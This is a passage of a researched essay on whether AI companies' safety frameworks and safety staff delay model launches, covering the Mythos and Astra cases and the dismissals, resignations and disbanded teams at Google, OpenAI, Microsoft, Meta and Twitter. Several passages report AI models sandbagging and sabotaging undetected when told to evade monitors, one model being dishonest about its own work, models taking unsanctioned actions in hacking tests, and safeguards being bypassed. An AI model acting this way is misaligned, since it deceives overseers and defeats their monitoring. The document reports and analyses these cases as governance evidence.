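A threshold delays a release only if the safeguards are finished after the model. Suppose a company needs ten months to build its safeguards and twelve to build the model. If it starts both together, the safeguards are ready two months early. If it starts the same safeguards six months later, they are ready in month 16 and the release is delayed by four months. Anthropic regards the pressure to prepare early, which it calls a "forcing function", as one of its policy's past successes.

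A framework probably changed Opus 4 without delaying it, so Opus 4 counts as a change in the list of outcomes. A critic could fairly use it to support step 2, because the policy worked as intended and the launch apparently went ahead on time.

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security requirement eight days before the launch, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. The earlier version excluded such insiders only if a state had compromised them. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, so a few employees made little difference. That may be right, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the earlier requirement would have delayed the launch.

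### Mythos and the missing threshold

Anthropic stated that its decision to withhold Mythos did not come from its policy. The policy has no threshold for hacking, which was the main reason Anthropic kept the model from the public. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

Of the dangers the policy does cover, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and thought the risk from new ones would stay low even after a general release. It considered the risk from misalignment very low, but higher than for earlier models. It decided that Mythos had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any previous model.

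Anthropic's policy would apparently have allowed it to sell Mythos to everyone in April. The delay is therefore strong evidence that fear of large-scale harm can keep a company's best model off the market, but it is not evidence that a safety framework can do so.

The system card also discusses the threshold for new biological weapons, which a model met at the time if it could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams make weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic recognised that, on a very literal reading, Mythos and many other models already met this threshold, because they make almost any researcher more productive. It instead applied the meaning it had intended, under which Mythos fell short, and said it would probably revise the wording.

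It did so on 26 May, two weeks before it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. A model now has to be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise need to recruit.

A company that can interpret its own threshold, and rewrite it between models, has considerable control over whether the threshold ever delays anything. Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and changed its threshold for automated research in two of them. The old wording was poor, since a threshold that nearly every model crosses is useless, and Anthropic explained the problem openly.

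The disclosure rules are similarly flexible. Under the current version, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than earlier models. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when staff start using the model. Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos 42 days after wide internal use began.

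### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's slowdown on Astra is the best candidate for a delay caused by a framework. The company named the threshold, tested the model against it, and published what it did next. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and Axios reported that the framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

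| What the 2025 framework called for | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extra safeguards during development for a model that has reached Critical or is expected to | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring, and paused Astra work that did not meet the new rules |
| A halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Paused some training and many other tasks, while smaller-scale work went on |
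| An expected update of the framework before any model reached Critical | Was still planning the update on 18 August, and on 1 September applied the 2025 definition of Critical |
| Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Judged on 1 September that it had them, and released the model on 3 September |

The second row shows the largest gap. Read strictly, the clause requires a complete stop, and OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. OpenAI could argue that the halt applies to models that are Critical, and that in early August it had found only that Astra might be. It could also treat the stricter controls it had already announced as the standard the clause requires.

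Neither defence is unreasonable, but under the second, "halt" may require very little. The closest thing to a general Critical standard in OpenAI's posts on Astra is a short statement that safeguards must cover both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI published that statement on the same day it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient.

The framework's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the two-week training pause. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. After the finding of 7 August, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. The break-in therefore started the slowdown, and the threshold widened and probably prolonged it.

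Sam Altman described the decision more broadly, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Executives could make that judgement without a framework, though publishing a threshold probably made the result harder to ignore.

The release also tested the policy. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor reliably than the previous model. In tests where staff told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

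OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because the model seemed unlikely to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

The framework permits this kind of trade-off because it accepts both good alignment and good monitoring as evidence that a model will not cause severe harm by itself. Company leaders decide whether the combination is enough. Different leaders could have seen the same results and waited longer without breaking any rule.

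OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over problems with honesty and with staying within its instructions. These reasons are consistent with the framework, whose 2025 text lists following instructions and not deceiving people among the ways a company can show that a model is safe. But Saachi Jain, who explained the decision publicly, did not attribute it to a particular clause.

### Laws that require a framework

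Governments have turned parts of these voluntary policies into law. GovAI says California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act built on them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the California law and the code of practice under the EU act. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance separate from its main policy.

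The legal definitions can cover smaller disasters than the voluntary ones. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's voluntary policy sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

California's law, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't require government approval before a model is released. The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a few weeks' revenue for a company that earns billions of dollars a year.

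Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that does not comply. The Commission could use this power to keep a model off the European market, but Article 93 does not require developers to get permission before releasing a new model. The American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June relied on national security powers instead.

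A legal duty to follow a published framework could still let safety staff argue that the law requires a change, which was the argument that worked best for privacy and ethics staff. It also gives company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a company could more easily end up breaking a promise to halt at a named threshold than a promise to consider halting.

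## Who was dismissed or sidelined, and why

Safety staff depend on executives who also run the business and may not welcome objections. Step 3 of the critique is that companies remove work that interferes a lot with their business and keep work that interferes little. If that is right, we would expect to find that people who worked on present harms lost their jobs after getting in the way of launches, while people who worked on catastrophic risk mostly kept theirs.

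Dismissals are better evidence on this question than resignations, because the company decides whom to dismiss. A resignation shows what the employee thought of the company.

### Three departures from Google

Meredith Whittaker had worked at Google for more than a decade when she organised staff against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone contract. Google decided in June 2018 not to renew the contract. That November she helped organise a walkout by about 20,000 employees over how Google handled sexual harassment. The following April she told colleagues that Google wanted her to give up her AI ethics work, including her role at the AI Now Institute, a research centre she had co-founded at New York University. Google denied retaliating. She resigned in July 2019 and says Google pushed her out.

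Google lost a contract because of her campaign, but no product launch was at stake. She reported the pressure on her job ten months after the Maven decision but only five months after the walkout, so the walkout may have been the bigger reason for it.

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and several co-authors, including Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It covered the electricity the models use, the prejudice they learn from text on the internet, and the risk that readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied that she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met her conditions, which included telling her who had reviewed the paper.

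Gebru also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising how Google treated women and minorities. She advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. On 2 December Google told her that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and that she had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, although the company needed two weeks. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

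Gebru's dispute with Google was about a research paper and an email. Google had a commercial interest in the paper's subject, because it already used language models in its search engine and was developing the chatbot LaMDA. But Gebru had not asked Google to hold back a product, and the paper came out in March 2021 anyway. Her case therefore doesn't show that bias work delays launches, though some people cite it as proof.

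Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, eleven weeks after Gebru left, in another case where no product launch was at stake. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. She had reportedly used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

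Afterwards, in May 2021, Google said it planned to double its AI ethics research staff to 200. A company can get rid of two outspoken leaders and still pay for their kind of work, particularly if it expects their successors to be easier to manage.

### Race, gender and labour organising

The Google cases have other possible explanations that have little to do with the burden of AI ethics work. Gebru is a Black woman, and Black women made up less than 2% of Google's American workforce at the time. Her email complained about how the company treated people like her, and Google cited it as a reason for ending her employment immediately.

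Google's treatment of employees outside AI research gives this explanation some independent support. April Curley, a Black recruiter, worked with historically Black colleges and was not in a position to delay AI products. She lost her job in 2020 and later sued, alleging that the company was systematically biased against Black staff. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $50 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

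Labour organising is the more obvious explanation in Whittaker's case. In November 2019 Google fired four employees who had been active in protests, saying they had broken its data-security rules. It later gave a similar reason for firing Mitchell. On the day Gebru's job ended, the US labour board accused Google of illegally firing two workers and spying on organisers. Most of these workers were engineers who had no part in ethics reviews.

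These explanations can all be partly true. Gebru was writing about bias in language models, complaining about bias at Google, and doing both in front of many colleagues. There is no comparable case of a Google researcher who published the same criticism but never sent such an email, so nobody can say which of these Google would have tolerated on its own.

### The executive who opposed adult mode

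Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had opposed the company's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a leave of absence. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. TechSpot adds that the man himself had complained about her, and that OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

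She is the only person dismissed in either field who is known to have opposed a particular product that was about to launch. At the time, OpenAI planned to release adult mode by the end of March. Her dismissal is therefore the best candidate for the kind of case step 3 describes, and it concerns present harms, as the critics would expect.

But the only link is timing. OpenAI gave a specific reason for removing her, and outsiders cannot judge the complaint. Removing her also did not save the product, which OpenAI shelved in March.

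### Dismissals of catastrophic-risk staff

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner had been on the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent some time on safety. The company accused both of leaking confidential information, according to a report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The article also says Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in an attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

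Aschenbrenner gave his version two months later, and Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in his newsletter post *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with directors after a security incident. The company reprimanded him for that. He said the leak it fired him for was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI replied that it had not fired him for taking his concerns to the board, and neither side mentioned a product launch.

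OpenAI fired three more members of its safety staff around 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the three had broken company policies on sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

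In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the researchers denied leaking concerns about Astra to a publication that had run an article on how well OpenAI could monitor it. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or limit METR's access.

Each also gave a separate account, collected in Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

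Balesni believes OpenAI fired three safety researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the evidence.

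The dispute's closest link to a product launch is the article about Astra, published on 1 September, two days before OpenAI released the model. If the company suspected the three of being the source, it may have thought they were trying to embarrass it just before an important release. But none of the three said they had asked for a delay. OpenAI fired them within days of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra over poor alignment results, so it was willing to give up a model because of catastrophic-risk work in the same week that it dismissed people who did some of that work.

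OpenAI may have had a good reason for the dismissal. Catastrophic-risk work includes keeping secrets, since a thief who learns how a company trains or guards a dangerous model could misuse that knowledge. A safety researcher who was careless with such information would be a serious problem. But an accusation as general as "mishandled sensitive information" is impossible to check, and a company could easily use it against someone who had told an auditor too much. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups.

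Google gave a similar reason for firing Mitchell in 2021. In six of the seven dismissals that neither side calls a resignation, the employer complained about how the person had handled information, and five of those six people were working or had worked on catastrophic risk. This suggests that companies punish staff more readily for what they tell others, or for how they gather evidence, than for asking to delay a product. People worried about a danger may also be more inclined to bend confidentiality rules.

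### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Directors Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo made the decision. At the time, OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit whose directors had a duty to its mission, not to investors.

Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Fortune (2024) recounted that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, quickly negotiated Altman's return amid fears that OpenAI could split. Sutskever apologised for his part, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board, and D'Angelo kept his.

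One dispute before Altman's firing was over a research paper, as with Gebru. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. Altman complained to her that the paper could harm OpenAI, then tried to get other directors to remove her. The directors also distrusted what he told them about safety procedures.

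A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the firing concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, but Toner has not said that the directors were trying to stop a particular launch either. Past launches contributed to the distrust, but no decision about a future launch is known to have been at stake.

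The outcome still matters for step 3. Directors who took catastrophic risk seriously had the formal power to remove the chief executive, used it, and lost their own seats within a week. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later revealed the Indian test of GPT-4, told Fortune (2024) that the company had removed three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The employees who forced the chief executive's reinstatement were about to be able to sell their shares at a high valuation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies are comfortable with catastrophic-risk work even when the people doing it gain real power. A critic could respond with a stronger version of the critique, that the companies are comfortable with this work only as long as those people have no real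 power.

### People who resigned

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said that it would not take vested shares from former staff. He also complained to Fortune of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate.

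Jan Leike, who ran the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not name GPT-4o or any other launch, though readers may infer a connection from the timing. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar work. Sutskever left OpenAI the same week as Leike and, according to Fortune, seemed to suggest that safety concerns were not his reason.

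Kokotajlo estimated that summer that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. He thought most of those who left had given up individually, though he could not speak for all their reasons. Their departures were a large loss for a company that was hiring quickly.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He had spent three years training models at the two companies and was not a member of a safety team. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

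Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. An executive at Anthropic can apparently say this in public. A critic might reply that such statements do not hurt the company, because customers keep buying Claude after hearing them. Neither man asked for a named model to be held back.

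David Robinson's complaint was more directly about launches. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI releases and had worked at the company for three and a half years, longer than most of his colleagues. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that the company's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

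Robinson objected to iterative deployment itself, OpenAI's name for releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He did not think regulation alone would be enough.

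Robinson published this five days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation doesn't contradict him, because a company can stop a model that fails its tests and still rush those tests. He had written the reports, so his view of the routine launches deserves more weight than a single cancellation does.

These resignations support the complaint that the work had too little influence over what the company did. None of them shows a company removing work because it was too burdensome. For Leike and Kokotajlo in 2024, the complaint is consistent with step 2, that catastrophic-risk work did little to delay current launches, but not with the suggestion that the companies had made catastrophic-risk staff welcome.

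### Four ethics teams

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 people. Microsoft moved most of the team elsewhere in the company in October 2022, leaving about seven people, and laid off the rest in March 2023. In a leaked recording of the October meeting, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the team that top executives were applying very high pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed".

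That remark is the most direct evidence linking the closure of an ethics team to product launches. Montgomery gave the speed of product releases as the reason for shrinking the team, though he did not say the team had delayed anything. Four months later, Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and its panel for sensitive uses, so some of the team's work continued without it. But the company lost the people who worked inside product teams from an early stage, when design changes disrupt deadlines least.

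Elon Musk's general wish to cut costs explains much of why Twitter closed its algorithmic fairness team, and no launch was involved. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, led the team, which had fewer than 20 members. In 2021 its researchers found that Twitter's photo-cropping software slightly favoured white people and women, and the company largely stopped using it. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and fired about half of its staff on 4 November, including all but one member of Chowdhury's team.

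Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of the staff moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the work of developing its main products. An earlier reorganisation had already shrunk the team, and Meta did not say how many people were on it. Meta had also disbanded a separate Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022.

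The reviewers who had objected to Bard worked on Google's Responsible Innovation team, which had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023. Google split up the team in January 2024, and its leader, Jen Gennai, left her role. Most of the staff moved to the trust and safety organisation, and Google said the change would strengthen their work and let it cover more products. Firing the reviewers would have been easier if Google had only wanted to get rid of people who recommended blocking a launch. But they did lose a team whose purpose was to apply Google's AI principles.

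General layoffs explain some of these closures but not all. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023, about 4.5% of its workforce. At that rate, a team of seven would lose about 0.3 people on average, but Microsoft laid off all seven. Companies choose whole projects to close, so a small team can easily lose everyone in a modest round of cuts. Laying off the whole team shows that somebody decided Microsoft could do without it, but not that the decision was about ethics. Meta and Google announced their biggest layoffs before they reorganised their teams in November 2023 and January 2024, and most of the staff on both teams kept a job.

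### Superalignment and a fifth of the computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team had about 20 people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, when Leike and Sutskever left, and said it would integrate the work more deeply across its research. The remaining staff moved to other teams, and co-founder John Schulman took charge of alignment until he left for Anthropic that August.

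OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023, but many people thought it had promised a fifth of everything it would have four years later. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 four years later, its actual promise would amount to 20 units, or 2% of the later total, rather than 200.

OpenAI apparently did not keep the smaller promise either. People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it never received anything close to the promised share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike's complaint about computing power is consistent with their account. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, later cited this as a promise OpenAI had been able to back away from even under non-profit oversight, according to NBC DFW.

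Superalignment's research did not delay a launch, but it competed with products for chips, which cannot run a safety experiment and train or serve a product at the same time. OpenAI seems to have given the products priority. It treated an expensive part of its catastrophic-risk work much as Microsoft and Google treated ethics staff. This is some of the best evidence for a general form of step 3, but it weakens the critics' case because the
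 work that lost out was on catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI's later reorganisations

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its advice was mostly about policy. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, the latest in a series of safety departures (Fortune, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, 2024). He said he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and he did not blame a product launch. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its members.

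OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to keep the company's work consistent with its aim that AGI should benefit everyone. It disbanded the team in February 2026, saying that the staff continued to do similar work elsewhere, and Achiam became chief futurist. According to *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (Lü, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, this was a nominal post in which he no longer had the authority to review new products before launch. If so, it is the clearest example of a company sidelining someone from launch decisions. Achiam announced in July that he was leaving after nearly nine years, and said there was no specific reason.

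Also in July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president, and the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described this as part of a long series of departures and disbanded teams. The head of ethics also left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) offered a less alarming explanation for these exits and those of several commercial executives, reporting that some saw them as a long-overdue removal of underperformers before the company went public.

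The loss of OpenAI's independent safety team did not reliably predict whether launches would stop. In July it was reasonable to expect safety staff to have less influence over releases, but over the next three months the company paused training, delayed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The break-in at Hugging Face may account for much of that, and OpenAI might have acted sooner with a separate safety organisation.

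Work on present harms at OpenAI went through a similar change. In September 2025 the company folded its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who worked on ChatGPT's personality and its tendency to flatter users, into the larger group that refines models after initial training. Comparing the two fields within OpenAI is more useful than comparing OpenAI with Twitter, and it shows no obvious preference for either field.

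In June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter about risk. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton compared them with the idealistic staff whom Meta, Google and Twitter had earlier hired to build safeguards against the harms of their social media platforms. Those companies later lost interest in that work as commercial pressure grew, and Newton saw the same cycle in work on AI risk.

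### The cases side by side

| Person or team | Kind of work | What happened | Was a launch at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittaker, Google | Present harms, labour organising | Resigned, July 2019; says Google pushed her out | No; a military contract |
| Gebru, Google | Present harms | Left, December 2020; disputed whether she resigned | No; a paper and an email |
| Mitchell, Google | Present harms | Dismissed, February 2021 | No |
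| Beiermeister, OpenAI | Present harms | Dismissed, January 2026 | Yes, adult mode; OpenAI denies a link |
| Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, OpenAI | Catastrophic risk; Izmailov only for a time | Dismissed, April 2024 | None known |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI | Catastrophic risk | Dismissed, about 1 October 2026 | None known |
| Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, OpenAI | Catastrophic risk, as directors | Lost board seats, November 2023 | No pending launch |
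| Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Catastrophic risk | Resigned, April 2024 | No single launch |
| Leike, OpenAI | Catastrophic risk | Resigned, May 2024 | None named; GPT-4o had just come out |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Training models | Resigned, September 2026 | None named |
| Robinson, OpenAI | Safety reports | Resigned, by October 2026 | The pace of launches in general |
| Ethics and society, Microsoft | Present harms | About 30 people, cut to 7, then closed in March 2023 | Yes, in general; pressure to ship OpenAI's models |
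| Ethics team, Twitter | Present harms | Fewer than 20 people; all but one dismissed, November 2022 | No |
| Responsible AI, Meta | Present harms | Size unknown; staff moved, November 2023 | None known |
| Responsible Innovation, Google | Present harms | About 30 people; most moved, January 2024 | None known; it had reviewed Bard |
| Superalignment, OpenAI | Catastrophic risk | About 20 people; leaders resigned and the rest moved, May 2024 | None known |
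| AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Catastrophic risk | Size unknown; leader resigned and staff moved, October 2024 | None known |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | Mostly catastrophic risk | Size unknown; staff moved, February 2026 | None known, but its leader reportedly lost a role in reviews |

The five dismissals at OpenAI in the table, from 2024 and 2026, are counterexamples to the claim that companies only dismiss people who work on present harms. Among the known disputes, only Beiermeister's dismissal and the closure of Microsoft's team are clearly connected to a launch, and both concern present harms. This supports the critics' comparison only slightly, because there are just two cases and one of them rests on timing.

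The table cannot show which kind of work is riskier for a career, because nobody has counted how many people do each kind or how many of them lose their jobs in a normal year. Almost all the catastrophic-risk cases come from OpenAI, which has had an unusual number of public disputes on many subjects, and most of the individual cases on present harms come from Google. A difference between the two fields could easily be a difference between the two employers.

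Layoffs have fallen more heavily on people working on present harms than on those working on catastrophic risk. Twitter and Microsoft laid off ethics staff, while OpenAI moved the members of its disbanded teams to other jobs. But American technology companies cut hundreds of thousands of jobs in 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI was growing throughout. A fairer test would be how a shrinking company treats its catastrophic-risk team, but no such case is well documented yet.

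Famous people are also over-represented. Gebru, Leike and Coxon had large audiences or attracted them quickly, and journalists follow OpenAI more closely than almost any other company. An anonymous ethics worker, who told Ali and colleagues that he had quit before he ever had to cancel a launch, fits step 3 better than most people in the table.

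## Why some safety work delays launches and other work does not

According to the critique, whether safety work conflicts with a launch depends on how soon the harm is expected. If that were right, work on harms expected sooner would cause more conflict at launch than work on harms expected later.

Two cases suggest that how soon a harm could occur does not determine whether safety work delays a launch. Google released Bard over its reviewers' objections, although the harms they feared could have reached users that week. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training because AI models might act against their developers' intentions, which critics in 2023 treated as a distant hypothetical. That harm was no longer distant by 2026, but it had come closer because the models had become more capable. Four other factors may therefore explain the delays better than timing: the law, the cost of the remedy,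 the model's abilities and the strength of competitors.

### Legal force

A company has to delay a launch when someone has the power to make it do so, whatever kind of harm is involved. Privacy law probably delayed Bard in the EU by four weeks, and in June 2026 the US government used national security powers to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. PBS reported that the order came after Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

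Legal duties don't explain every delay, since no law required OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra or Microsoft to postpone Recall. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for its decision but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Legal duties also don't always cause delays. For example, Meta automated privacy reviews that it had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to carry out.

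### What the remedy costs

One explanation is that safety work conflicts more with a launch when the fix removes more of the product. A company can fix some problems by adding a filter, but others require it to remove a feature, and a few require it to drop the product entirely.

For example, Anthropic could sell Fable 5, a model it had withheld under the name Mythos, because a filter passed the riskier requests to a weaker model. According to Axios, the filter also catches some requests connected with distillation, in which someone trains another model on Fable's answers. The filter is therefore easier for Anthropic to accept, because it protects the company from imitators as well as protecting the public from hackers.

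Filters can still interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could mistake such work for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action before continuing, while a flagged task that a business runs through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its own work even when the request was harmless, so a filter on users' requests could not fix the problem. OpenAI dropped the model. A filter could not fix Bard either, because it could give false advice on almost any subject, but Google released it anyway. How hard a problem is to fix predicts how strongly people will argue about a launch, but not whether the company will go ahead with it.

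### Whether the model has the dangerous ability

For years, catastrophic-risk testers looked for abilities that models mostly did not have. Even when OpenAI trained its open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible in 2025, the model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Bias reviewers could find problems from the start, because even early language models could repeat prejudice.

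This explains the change in 2026 better than time or law does. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, by that August the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most came from Mythos 5.

A dangerous ability does not always delay a launch. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's biological weapons threshold, but it released the model with safeguards already in place and no known delay. But fear of an ability can delay a launch before the model has it, particularly when the developer loses no sales by waiting. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nearly nine months, although the model was very weak by later standards.

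### How strong competitors are

A company that is behind has more to lose by waiting. This fits Google, which held back a chatbot in 2020 and overruled its reviewers in 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular. It may also fit Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, argues that Anthropic had "little to lose" by withholding a model that outperformed its top competitors. Mythos scored 83.1% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 66.6% for Anthropic's own Opus 4.6. But on graduate-level science questions, it beat Google's best model by only 0.2 percentage points.

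Astra does not fit this explanation. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 while Anthropic, its closest rival, said its own models needed no pause if it followed its safeguards. Both companies were preparing to go public.

Companies also compete for researchers, which can push them to delay launches. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI if the company hadn't paused. He expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. Market pressure may therefore explain why OpenAI delayed Astra by weeks instead of months, even if it doesn't explain the decision to delay.

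### Safety research that helps sales

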